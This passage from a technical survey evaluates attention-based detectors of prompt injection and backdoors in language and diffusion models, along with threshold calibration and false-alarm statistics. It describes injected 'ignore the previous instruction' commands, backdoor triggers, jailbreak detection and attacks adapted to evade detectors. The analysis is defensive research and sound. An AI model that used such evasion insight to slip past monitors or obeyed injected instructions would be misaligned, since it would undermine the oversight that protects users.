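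When TCAP averaged all the heads in each layer instead of selecting some, its F1 score for the blended picture fell to 43, 22 and 15 on the three models. The score also varied with the number of heads selected: for the wave pattern on LLaVA-NeXT, it was 1 with six heads, 62 with eight, 90 with ten and 77 with fourteen. A defender without labelled samples couldn't run this comparison to find the best setting, but ten heads and eight layers worked on all three models.

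The evidence for using only deep layers is less clear. For the blended picture on LLaVA-NeXT, the paper gives two F1 scores for using all layers, 32 in one experiment and 90 in another. For the wave pattern, using all layers reduced the score to 14.

### Attention lost by the user's instruction

Group measurements can also reveal an attack on a clean model. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in text the model has to process, such as a web page or an email. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how much attention the last token of the input gives to the user's original instruction. In certain heads, this attention fell when the text contained an injected instruction, and they called this drop the distraction effect. The drop was larger for kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

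To find these heads, they used 30 harmless sentences and the same sentences with an added command to ignore the previous instruction and say a random word. They kept a head if

μ(clean) − 4σ(clean) > μ(attack) + 4σ(attack)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the attention mass on the original instruction. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B met this condition, which is roughly three heads. The average over the selected heads is the focus score, and a low score suggests an attack.

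Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the published code computes something slightly different from the paper:

focus = M(instruction) / (M(instruction) + M(data))

The ratio leaves out attention to tokens outside the instruction and the data, including a sink on the start token. If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the instruction, 0.20 to the data and 0.50 to the start token, its focus is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. If an injection changes the first two to 0.10 and 0.40, the focus falls to 0.20.

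On short prompts, Attention Tracker had an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00 across five models and two datasets. Using all of Llama 3's heads instead of the selected ones lowered the AUC on one of the datasets from 0.99 to 0.82.

Text length could also affect this score. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, a 20-token instruction would have a focus score of 0.20 with 80 tokens of data and 0.01 with 1,980. Hung and colleagues found that Llama 3's focus score fell much more slowly than the text grew, and concluded that length had little effect.

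Attention Tracker performed worse in later tests on longer inputs. Kawasaki and Lee tried it on the same five models with inputs from AI agents, which read the results of tools such as a banking service. The average AUC was still 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the attack is inside long, structured tool results. On AgentDojo, the focus scores of clean and attacked inputs largely overlapped. Kawasaki and Lee could use only 51 AgentDojo samples, so the exact figure is uncertain.

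Choosing the heads from AgentDojo data raised the average AUC only to 0.62. Besides length, another problem was Attention Tracker's assumption that the instruction always loses attention during an attack. The method discards heads that give the instruction a larger share of attention, but these made up 42% of the heads in one model. Kawasaki and Lee instead gave each head a positive or negative weight according to how its attention to the instruction changed, and the AUC rose to 0.94. But when they learned the weights from other datasets, the AUC on AgentDojo was at most 0.65, so the direction of the change didn't carry over from one kind of input to another.

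False positives are a problem on long documents too. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on synthetic papers, résumés, email threads and code changes thousands of tokens long. The attacks impersonated an authority, such as a conference committee that had already accepted the paper.

| Document | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper | 43% | 3% |
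| Résumé | 35% | 0% |
| Email thread | 43% | 21% |
| Code change | 23% | 19% |

Attention Tracker still did better than guessing, while several other detectors flagged either every document or none. Long documents may lower the focus score, which would explain the many false alarms, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause. *AttnTrace* (2025) offers a partial remedy by running the detector only on the three passages that seem to influence the answer most. In a different setting, *BASIS* (2026) reports a nearly perfect AUC for Attention Tracker, so the detector's measured performance depends heavily on the benchmark.

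Attention Tracker also seems better at detecting successful injections than failed ones. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested it on two recent models, with 2,000 attacks per model. They split the attacks by whether the model followed the injected instruction and compared each group with the same 1,000 clean inputs.

| Model | AUC, successful attacks | AUC, failed attacks |
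|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 0.64 |

PIShield, a detector trained to recognise injections, had the opposite pattern. On Qwen, its AUC was 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones. A blatant injection may be easy for a model to recognise and therefore to refuse, in which case the original instruction would keep much of its attention.

The successful and failed attacks used different texts, which weakens the comparison. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey added a sentence to some failed attacks telling the model to treat the injected instruction as the controlling request. These strengthened attacks made up 7% of the successes on Qwen but 41% on Gemma. The extra sentence might draw attention away from the original instruction whether or not the model obeys the injected one. A fairer test would match successful and failed attacks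 for length, wording and position. Running the same injected text several times with random sampling would not work, because the focus score is computed before the model writes anything and would be identical in every run.

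## Similarity between heads and change over time

Some detectors compare attention within a single run of the model, either between heads, from one moment to the next, or between a head's normal output and its output after a deliberate disturbance. They don't need a second model or a copy of the input without the trigger, but they do need clean inputs to establish how similar or changeable the attention usually is.

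### Comparing heads with each other

In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin and colleagues report that a trigger makes some heads unusually similar. They take only the block of each head's attention map in which the generated tokens attend to the prompt, flatten it row by row into a vector, and compute the cosine similarity between the vectors of two heads. A value near 1 means the two heads distribute their attention over the prompt in almost the same way.

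Three backdoors were trained into Llama 2. The trigger is a rare word such as "cf" in a text version of BadNets, a sentence structure in HiddenKiller, and a combination of several phrases in CBA. The table gives the 99th percentile of the similarities, the value that only 1% of them exceed.

| Backdoor | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller | 0.885 | 0.972 |
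| CBA | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues suggest that many heads attend to the trigger because it is such an easy cue, while on clean text they attend to different features from one another. The rise for HiddenKiller is notable because its trigger is a sentence structure, which leaves little for measures such as focus drifting to detect.

The table compares clean and triggered inputs to backdoored models, although one passage describes it as comparing backdoored and clean models. The comparison lacks several controls. Jin and colleagues don't report similarities for a clean model or for harmless insertions. They also didn't test clean inputs that lead to the attacker's answer, which matters because the attention rows they compare belong to the tokens of that answer.

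### Heads that agree because of a sink

Heads in clean models can be very similar too. In *CHAI*, Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that a model could merge to save computation. In one layer of LLaMA-7B, 28 of the 32 heads formed a single cluster on an ordinary sentence, with correlations above 0.95. (Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean.) Over 1,024 ordinary texts, heads were weakly correlated in the first layer, but the correlation rose in later layers. *ProxyAttn* (2025) reports that the heads of a Llama model largely favour the same tokens in long texts and differ mainly in how concentrated their attention is.

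Attention sinks explain much of this. The two rows in the discussion of distances that shared only a sink, with 0.90 of each row on it, had a similarity of 0.988, which is higher than the triggered value for HiddenKiller. If two heads each give a weight s to the sink and the rest to one token of their own, the similarity is

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

By this formula, a rise in the sink weight from 0.77 to 0.92 would produce the whole BadNets effect. For HiddenKiller the rise would be from 0.74 to 0.85, and for CBA from 0.78 to 0.94. If each head spreads the rest of its attention over several tokens that the other heads don't attend to, a lower sink weight gives the same similarity. For example, with 0.70 on the sink and 0.03 on each of ten other tokens, the similarity is 0.98.

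If idle heads return to the attention sink, as they may in TCAP's experiments, a backdoor could cause such a rise in similarity without any head attending to the trigger. Cosine similarity can't distinguish heads that all attend to the sink from heads that all attend to the trigger.

Removing the sink first would help. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives the necessary step, which is to delete the sink's column and rescale the rows, as one would for an inserted word. Here is the effect on some invented pairs of heads:

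| Weights in each of the two heads | Similarity with the sink | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on the sink, 0.10 on a token of its own | 0.988 | 0 |
| 0.80 on the sink, 0.05 on "truly", 0.15 on a token of its own | 0.966 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 on the sink, 0.15 on "cf", 0.05 on a token of its own | 0.996 | 0.90 |

With the sink included, the trigger and the harmless word differ by only 0.03. Without it, they differ by 0.80.

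Removing the start token can also reveal a trigger that replaces it as the attention sink, as in the CLIP text encoder that Wang and colleagues examined. If every head simply shifted its attention from the start token to the trigger, the similarity between heads would stay the same. With the start token removed, only the heads of the backdoored model would still have similar attention patterns.

The right tokens to remove depend on the model, however. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B divides its sink attention between two tokens, while Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token instead of the first. If two heads give 0.45 to each of two sinks and 0.10 to a token of their own, their similarity is still 0.95 after removing one sink. Rescaling also magnifies tiny weights. When a head gives 0.99 to the sink, the remaining 0.01 is scaled up to sum to 1, though it has little influence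 on the output. It is safer to leave such heads out.

Jin and colleagues don't report similarities without sinks, so it is unknown how much of their effect would remain. The normal level of similarity also depends on the model's design. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) studies a transformer in which each head computes two attention maps and subtracts one from the other. The heads in this design were less alike than those in an ordinary transformer, so a cut-off set on one design may not suit the other.

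### Gradient importance and the safety score

Jin and colleagues recognise that harmless heads can be very similar, and so they also measure how much each head matters. For a head with output H and a model with training error L, the importance is

G = E |Hᵀ ∂L/∂H|

where E is the average over examples. This estimates how much the error would change if one switched the head off. An idle head should have a low value. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* supports this with an experiment that switched off heads one at a time in three models. In the deeper layers, heads with stronger sinks mattered less to the models' accuracy on exam questions.

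The safety score combines the two measures:

safety = 1 − [α × (highest similarity to any other head) + (1 − α) × G / (highest G of any head)]

They set α to 0.7. They call a head suspicious if its score is below 0.3 and safe if it is above 0.7.

With these settings, taking importance into account keeps very few harmless heads from counting as suspicious. If a head's highest similarity is 0.988, as in the sink example, its score is 0.308 minus 0.3 times its relative importance, so it counts as suspicious unless its importance is less than about 3% of the highest in the model. It is also hard for a head to count as safe, because even one with no importance must have a similarity below 0.43 to every other head, and two heads that each give half their attention to the same sink already reach 0.50. The score also uses each head's whole map instead of the block of generated tokens. In a decoder's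 map, the first row always gives its full weight to the first token, which makes all heads a little more alike.

The repair based on this score weakens backdoors. It trains the suspicious heads to imitate the average map of the safe ones, then fine-tunes the model on clean samples, changing the suspicious heads much more slowly than the others. Across 32 combinations of model, task and attack, the repair lowered the attack success rate from 76–100% to 9–30%, compared with 31–69% for fine-tuning alone. But Jin and colleagues didn't apply the same treatment to randomly chosen heads, so the result doesn't show that the score identifies the heads responsible for the backdoor.

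They propose monitoring every input and starting the repair when the similarity is abnormally high. A false alarm would alter a model that was working properly. They give neither a cut-off for the alarm nor a false positive rate.

### How attention changes while an image forms

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps, often 50, until an image remains. The prompt influences the image through cross-attention, in which the queries come from positions in the image and the keys and values come from the prompt's tokens. Each row of the attention map therefore corresponds to an image position, and the column for one token, arranged as a grid, shows which parts of the image attend to that token. These grids change from step to step as the image forms.

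Early work ignored changes between steps. *T2IShield* (2024) averaged each token's grid over all the steps and reported that a trigger makes the other tokens' grids resemble its own, which it called the assimilation phenomenon. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew et al., 2024) then found that this didn't occur in an attack based on Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching a model a new concept.

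Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, measured how fast attention changes. They focused on the end token, which marks the end of the prompt and summarises its content. With a clean prompt, the end token's attention grid changed faster than the other tokens' grids in the early steps, but with a triggered prompt it changed more slowly. They think attention normally moves from the summary to the important words, and that a backdoor slows this movement.

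The simpler of their two detectors, DAA-I, works as follows. For each token i and step t, it computes the Frobenius norm of the change in the token's grid M:

Δᵢ(t) = ‖Mᵢ(t + 1) − Mᵢ(t)‖

The detector subtracts the average change of the other tokens from that of the end token at each of three early steps and adds up the differences. It flags the prompt if the total is at most 0.00048. For example, if the other tokens change by an average of 0.0046 per step and the end token changes by 0.0050, the total is 3 × 0.0004 = 0.0012, and the prompt passes. If the end token changes by only 0.0044, the total is −0.0006, and the detector flags the prompt.

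DAA-S also accounts for similarities between the grids. It assigns a number to each token and lets these numbers evolve according to

dX/dt = FX + cAX

X holds the numbers, F makes each of them decay towards zero, and A pulls the numbers of tokens with similar grids towards each other. The constant c sets the strength of this pull. DAA-S then compares the end token's number with the others in the same way as before. Wang and colleagues prove that the system always stabilizes, but this does not show how well it separates clean prompts from triggered ones.

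The experiments used six backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion for each of five attacks, four to choose the settings and two for testing. The clean prompts were the triggered ones with the trigger removed. The table compares DAA-S with the Frobenius-norm version of T2IShield.

| Attack | Trigger | F1, DAA-S | F1, T2IShield | AUC, DAA-S | AUC, T2IShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | lookalike letter | 99.0 | 96.9 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
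| VillanDiffusion | word | 96.5 | 80.0 | 0.995 | 0.889 |
| EvilEdit | phrase | 74.8 | 7.8 | 0.802 | 0.571 |
| IBA | sentence structure | 66.7 | 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.941 |
| BadT2I | invisible character and a word | 60.5 | 22.2 | 0.613 | 0.599 |
| *Average* | | *79.5* | *41.5* | *0.877* | *0.800* |

The average F1 score overstates the advantage of measuring change. For IBA, T2IShield almost always ranked triggered prompts above clean ones, with an AUC of 0.941, yet its F1 score was close to zero because its fixed cut-off was badly placed. Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off for DAA-S using other backdoors of the same five kinds, which a defender facing a new attack wouldn't have. The average gap in AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is only 0.077. On BadT2I, DAA-S did worse than a detector that flags everything, which would get an F1 score of 66.7 on equal numbers of clean and triggered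 prompts.

False positive rates are not reported, but the F1 scores can be used to calculate upper limits. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned prompts, at most about 2% of clean prompts could be false alarms for Rickrolling, and up to 67% for EvilEdit. The test also includes no harmless insertions, so it doesn't rule out that an unusual but harmless word might slow the end token as well.

DAA-S is faster than T2IShield, taking 0.41 seconds per prompt compared with about 3.2 seconds. It needs only the first few of the 50 steps, so it can stop a triggered prompt before the image is generated. An attacker who knows about the method can try to avoid changing the end token. When Wang and colleagues modified EvilEdit in this way, the AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.828, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 80% to 56%.

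### Disturbing the attention and measuring the response

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, don't wait for an anomaly to appear by itself. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax and measures how far the head's output moves:

R(λ) = softmax(λS)V

S holds the scores and V the value vectors. A factor below 1 evens out the attention, and a factor above 1 sharpens it. For the row for "great" in the film-review example, the effect on the weights would be:

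| λ | the | film | was | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The size of the response depends on the original weights and on how much the value vectors differ. With only two tokens, scores a and b, weights p₁ and p₂, and single numbers v₁ and v₂ as values, the output changes at the rate

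dR/dλ = p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

when λ is close to 1. For a given difference in values, the rate is zero if the weights are equal, 0.198 times that difference if they are 0.90 and 0.10, and only 0.007 times if they are 0.999 and 0.001. A trigger that takes a moderate share of the attention could therefore make the output more sensitive, while one that takes nearly all of it could make the output less sensitive. Li and colleagues accordingly don't assume a fixed direction. Their theorem shows that a small change in λ separates the average responses to clean and triggered prompts if their sensitivities differ. It doesn't prove that they differ, and it applies only near λ = 1, whereas SET uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20.

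For each prompt, SET records the mean squared change in the cross-attention output for every factor, over the first five steps and a selection of layers. It also scales the attention between image positions, which strengthens the effect. A small neural network turns these measurements into a point z. Using 1,000 clean prompts, SET learns a sphere with centre c and radius R that contains most of the clean points, and it flags a new prompt if

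‖z − c‖² > R²

SET needs no triggered examples for this. Li and colleagues tested it on the same five attacks, with 1,000 prompts for each, and also retested DAA-S.

| Attack | AUC, DAA-S | AUC, SET | Accuracy, SET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 0.960 | 0.996 | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.820 | 0.996 | 96.9% |
| EvilEdit | 0.766 | 0.834 | 65.1% |
| IBA | 0.783 | 0.929 | 64.9% |
| BadT2I | 0.973 | 0.999 | 99.3% |
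| *Average* | *0.860* | *0.951* | *84.8%* |

For IBA, the AUC shows that SET usually places triggered prompts farther from the centre than clean ones, but its accuracy is only 64.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The learned radius is therefore badly placed for this attack. Li and colleagues give no false positive rate. On a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to twice the error rate. For Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, SET can therefore have flagged at most 6% of the clean prompts. For EvilEdit and IBA, the two rates add up to about 70%, and the accuracy alone isn't enough to work out how much of this is false alarms.

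Another weakness of the EvilEdit test is that a detector could score well by recognising cats. The clean prompts were random picture captions, while the triggered prompts were all captions about cats, with "cat" replaced by "beautiful cat". Ordinary cat captions, and captions with a harmless adjective before "cat", would have been better controls.

The two studies also report different results for the same detectors. DAA-S had an AUC of 0.613 on BadT2I in its own paper and 0.973 in the retest, while on IBA it fell from 0.975 to 0.783. The version of T2IShield that compares grids through their covariance went from 0.815 to 0.055 on IBA, which means it ranked the triggered prompt as more normal than the clean one in almost every comparison. Part of the disagreement may arise because Wang and colleagues compared each triggered prompt with its own clean version, whereas Li and colleagues mostly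 compared different captions. Differences in how the two groups trained the backdoors could also matter.

SET is sensitive to its own settings. Changing only the number of clean prompts gave these average AUCs:

| Clean prompts | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.378 | 0.618 | 0.951 | 0.445 | 0.701 |

Li and colleagues suggest that too many clean samples enlarge the clean region, but the AUC depends on the order of the distances, not on the radius. Other changes lowered the AUC just as much. It was 0.338 without scaling the attention between image positions, and ranged from 0.143 to 0.683 with other choices of denoising steps. Values below 0.5 mean that triggered prompts tended to lie closer to the clean centre than clean prompts did, perhaps because a backdoor makes the model respond more uniformly. A defender who has only clean prompts couldn't tell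 which settings produce this reversal. The average of 0.951 comes from the best settings on the attacks that Li and colleagues tested.

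## Setting a threshold and counting false alarms

SET and T2IShield ranked most triggered IBA prompts above clean ones but still classified prompts poorly, because their cut-offs were in the wrong place. The usual way to choose a cut-off is to score a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, all clean, and take a high percentile of the scores. With the 95th percentile, 5% of these inputs score above the cut-off by construction, and about 5% of new clean inputs should too, provided they resemble the old ones.

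### The percentiles in X-GRAAD

For X-GRAAD, Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean calibration scores for BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and at the 65th for ALBERT, whose scores are lower and closer together. The detector therefore flags about 5% of the clean calibration texts for most models and about 35% for ALBERT. Das and colleagues justify these percentiles as roughly the mean plus two standard deviations and the mean plus one, but in a normal distribution those points are the 97.7th and 84th percentiles. The familiar 95% and 68% are the shares of values within two and one standard deviations on both sides of the mean, while X-GRAAD flags only high scores.

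ALBERT classified about 94% of clean news articles correctly even with a false positive rate of 35%. X-GRAAD alters the texts it flags instead of rejecting them, so a false alarm lowers accuracy only if the model then mislabels the altered text. Most news articles contain plenty of unaltered words that indicate the right topic.

X-GRAAD does more harm on short film reviews. In the tests with three phrase triggers, it lowered BERT's accuracy on clean reviews by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. If it flagged 5% of the reviews, a net 18–28% of those flagged went from a right label to a wrong one. This has little effect on overall accuracy because X-GRAAD flags so few reviews. If a service blocked flagged texts or sent them to a person, every false alarm would block a clean text or create an unnecessary check.

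For ALBERT on film reviews with the LWS attack, lowering the cut-off from the 95th to the 45th percentile raised accuracy on clean reviews, even though the defence altered more of them. Das and colleagues suggest that the changes push poisoned texts back towards their correct labels, but clean accuracy is measured without any poisoned texts, so the rise remains unexplained.

### Conformal p-values

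A percentile doesn't show how unusual a particular input is, or how many clean inputs a very low false positive rate requires. A conformal p-value does both. For a suspect input with score s and n clean inputs, it is

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

In the worked example for X-GRAAD, the review with "cf" scored 4.00 and the one with "truly" scored 2.08. Suppose that 4 of 999 clean reviews score at least 4.00 and 59 score at least 2.08. The p-values are then 5/1,000 = 0.005 and 60/1,000 = 0.06. A detector that flags reviews with p-values of 0.01 or less would flag only the one with "cf".

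If a new input is clean and comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This holds for any distribution of scores. Even a detector that scored texts at random would have a false positive rate of 1%, but it would catch 1% of the poisoned inputs.

With n clean inputs, the p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), even for an input that scores higher than all of them. A p-value of 0.0001 therefore requires at least 9,999 clean inputs. The clean set that Das and colleagues reserved from SST-2 has 1,384 reviews, so it can't support a false positive rate below about 0.07%.

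There is a further catch, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, examine in detail. The limit on false positives holds on average over all the clean sets one might have collected. A company has only one clean set, and its actual rate may be higher or lower. Their formula for the spread gives these ranges, each of which covers 95% of possible clean sets:

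| Clean inputs | Target rate | Range of actual rates |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.037% |

With the minimum number of clean inputs, the actual false-alarm rate can be nearly four times the target. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of clean sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 clean inputs, their correction raises a p-value from 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, so the detector misses more attacks.

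Kou, Hou and colleagues (*IDEA*, 2026) used a conformal cut-off to detect backdoors in agents that operate a phone from screenshots. Their score comes from changing the instruction and parts of the image, not from attention. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flagged an average of 0.6–0.8% of clean steps across 20 splits of the data, but 7 of 298 (2.3%) in the worst split. At a target of 0.5%, the cut-off depended on only one or two clean scores, so they claim detection only at 1%.

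The false alarm rate is also an average over inputs. All of the false alarms came from the roughly 5% of clean steps that put the agent in an unusual internal state, and the detector flagged about one in seven of those. Someone who works with unusual screens all day would therefore see a false alarm rate far above 1%.

The type of calibration data determines which error the method limits. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) calibrates on samples presumed to be poisoned, so its guarantee limits missed attacks but not false alarms. *CBD* (2023), a detector for whole models, points out that a detection guarantee is worthless by itself, since a detector that always raises the alarm satisfies it. Calibrating on clean inputs limits false alarms but not missed attacks, and an attacker who knows the measure may train the backdoor to keep the scores of poisoned inputs below the cut-off.

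### When the clean inputs change

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration inputs and a new clean input are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. This holds for independent draws from one source, but not when the calibration inputs are film reviews and the new inputs are emails or program code, because the length and type of a text both affect the model's attention.

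Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how much this matters for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model past its safety training. These detectors use hidden states or gradients instead of attention, but they also need cut-offs. With cut-offs set for 5% false positives on 200 curated instructions, a detector called MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless messages from real users, depending on the model. Calibrating on equally small samples of real messages gave lower rates, so the small sample size did not explain the high rates.

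Recalibrating MTK's threshold on real messages brought its false positive rate to 3.2–5.4%. But on Llama 2, its average detection rate over 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The old threshold had flagged almost a quarter of ordinary messages.

A change of format alone can cause false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a detector of prompt injections flagged 72% of harmless texts wrapped in JSON, a common data format, and 92% of those with a prefix that resembled an instruction. Another detector kept a low false positive rate in a new domain, program code, but missed far more attacks there.

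Changing the threshold doesn't always help. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a detector that gave very high scores to harmless documents from a new source. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed 98–99% of the attacks.

If the calibration set contains some inputs of the new kind, one can give them more weight. Suppose code makes up 50 of 1,000 clean texts but half of the texts in use. Each code sample then gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each prose sample a weight of 0.50/0.95 = 0.53, and one computes the p-value by adding up weights instead of counting texts. Weighting assumes that only the mix has changed, not the texts within each group. It also can't help with a kind of text missing from the calibration set, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains.

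*Beyond Validity* (2026) notes that the smallest possible p-value differs between inputs because the calculation includes the new input's own weight. In this example, the minimum is 10/1,010, or about 0.01, for code and 0.0005 for prose, so no code input could be flagged at a limit of 0.001, however strange its attention.

### Base rates

Most inputs to a real system are clean, so even a small false positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are poisoned and that a detector catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 poisoned inputs and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is real.

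| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 50% |

The false positive rate would have to be 95/999,900, or about 0.0095%, just for false alarms to equal real ones. A conformal cut-off that low requires at least 10,525 clean calibration inputs. Improving detection hardly helps, because catching all 100 poisoned inputs would add only five real alarms.

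The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of inputs that are poisoned,

precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) applies this formula to detectors that read records of an agent's actions. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, a detection rate of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for every true alarm. The paper also audits eleven published evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of their mixed test sets, and none of them varied that share.

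The detector's precision also depended on the choice of harmless sessions. At the same attack rate, it was 11.7% when those sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all deliberately difficult.

### Testing a thousand heads at once

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. Suppose a detector tests each head separately at a false positive rate of 0.1% and flags an input if any head looks abnormal. If the heads were independent, the chance that a clean input passed every test would be 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 36%, so the detector would flag 64% of clean inputs. If the tests always gave the same result for every head, it would flag only 0.1%. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between.

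The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 1%, each head gets 0.01/1,024, or about 0.00001. This works whether or not the heads are independent, but conformal p-values that small require at least 102,399 clean inputs. The correction is also stricter than necessary when many heads behave alike.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are false alarms. To keep this rate at or below a chosen level q, it sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k. With 1,024 heads and q = 1%, a single abnormal head still needs a p-value of about 0.00001 or less to be flagged, but if 100 heads are abnormal together, p-values of about 0.00098 or less are enough.

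In a clean input, every flagged head is a false alarm, so limiting the false discovery rate to 1% also limits the chance of any alarm to 1%. This limit is guaranteed if the heads are independent, but it may not hold under some kinds of dependence.

A detector can instead combine the heads into one score before setting a cut-off. It expresses each head's value in standard deviations from that head's clean mean, then takes the maximum over the heads. The cut-off is a percentile of these maxima on a separate set of clean inputs. There is only one test per input, and the clean maxima already reflect any dependence between heads. X-GRAAD does this with tokens, using a percentile of the highest token score from each clean text.

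| Method, for 1,024 heads | Limit on false positives | Fewest clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Each head at 0.1%, uncorrected | 64% if the heads are independent | 999 |
| Bonferroni | 1% | 102,399 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, one abnormal head | 1% if the heads are independent | 102,399 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 100 abnormal heads | 1% if the heads are independent | 1,023 |
| Maximum score | 1% | 99 |

The best way to decide whether an input is poisoned is usually to calibrate a cut-off for the maximum score across heads. This takes at least 99 clean inputs, and with only 99 the actual false-alarm rate is very uncertain. The main weakness of this method is that a few heads with erratic scores can raise the cut-off for every head. For triggers that shift many heads slightly, the same calibration works with the mean of the k highest scores.

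False discovery rate control is more useful for sorting a large batch of inputs. The inputs' p-values aren't independent because they are all computed from the same clean set. If that set has unusually low scores, every new input looks suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works on average in this situation. Their proof covers different inputs scored with the same measure, but not different heads on the same input. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) adds that the guarantee no longer holds once the p-values are reweighted for a change of domain.

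This procedure also needs many clean inputs when attacks are rare. To flag 100 inputs in a million at a false discovery rate of 10%, it needs p-values of at most 100 × 0.10/1,000,000 = 0.00001, which requires at least 99,999 clean inputs.

Other ways of combining p-values can produce far more false positives than intended. Fisher's method tests whether a batch contains any outlier by adding up the logarithms of the p-values. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many test inputs as clean ones, its false positive rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

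### Confidence limits for whole models

A detector for whole models needs clean models for calibration and testing, and these are much scarcer than clean texts. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged none of 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)¹³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206

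The true rate could therefore be as high as about 21%. In a repository of 100,000 clean models, that would mean some 21,000 false alarms. The limit for other numbers of clean models, none of them flagged, is as follows:

| Clean models tested | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The second row shows EntropyScan, which Ge and colleagues tested on 96 harmless models. The calculation assumes that the models are independent draws from those the detector will be used on. Because all 96 were fine-tuned in much the same way, it understates the uncertainty.

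Detection rates are uncertain as well. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors, which gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 95%. Many of these models were variants of the same few base models with the same trigger, which adds to the uncertainty.

A detector that raises no false alarms on a large test set may still raise some in use, so a report should give an upper limit on the false positive rate. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, and they reported a false positive rate of at most 0.4%. At an attack rate of 2%, this meant a precision of at least 77%, whereas a false positive rate of zero would imply 100%.

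### Detection at a low false positive rate

The AUC, which many papers call AUROC, averages the detection rate over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. Few people would run a detector that flags 30% of clean inputs, but the AUC gives the detection rate at that setting the same weight as the detection rate near 1%.

Suppose detector A scores 80% of poisoned inputs above every clean input and gives the other 20% scores typical of clean inputs. Its AUC is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90, and it catches about 80% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Detector B scores every poisoned input above 95% of the clean inputs but below the remaining 5%. Its AUC is higher, at 0.95, but it catches no attacks at the same false positive rate.

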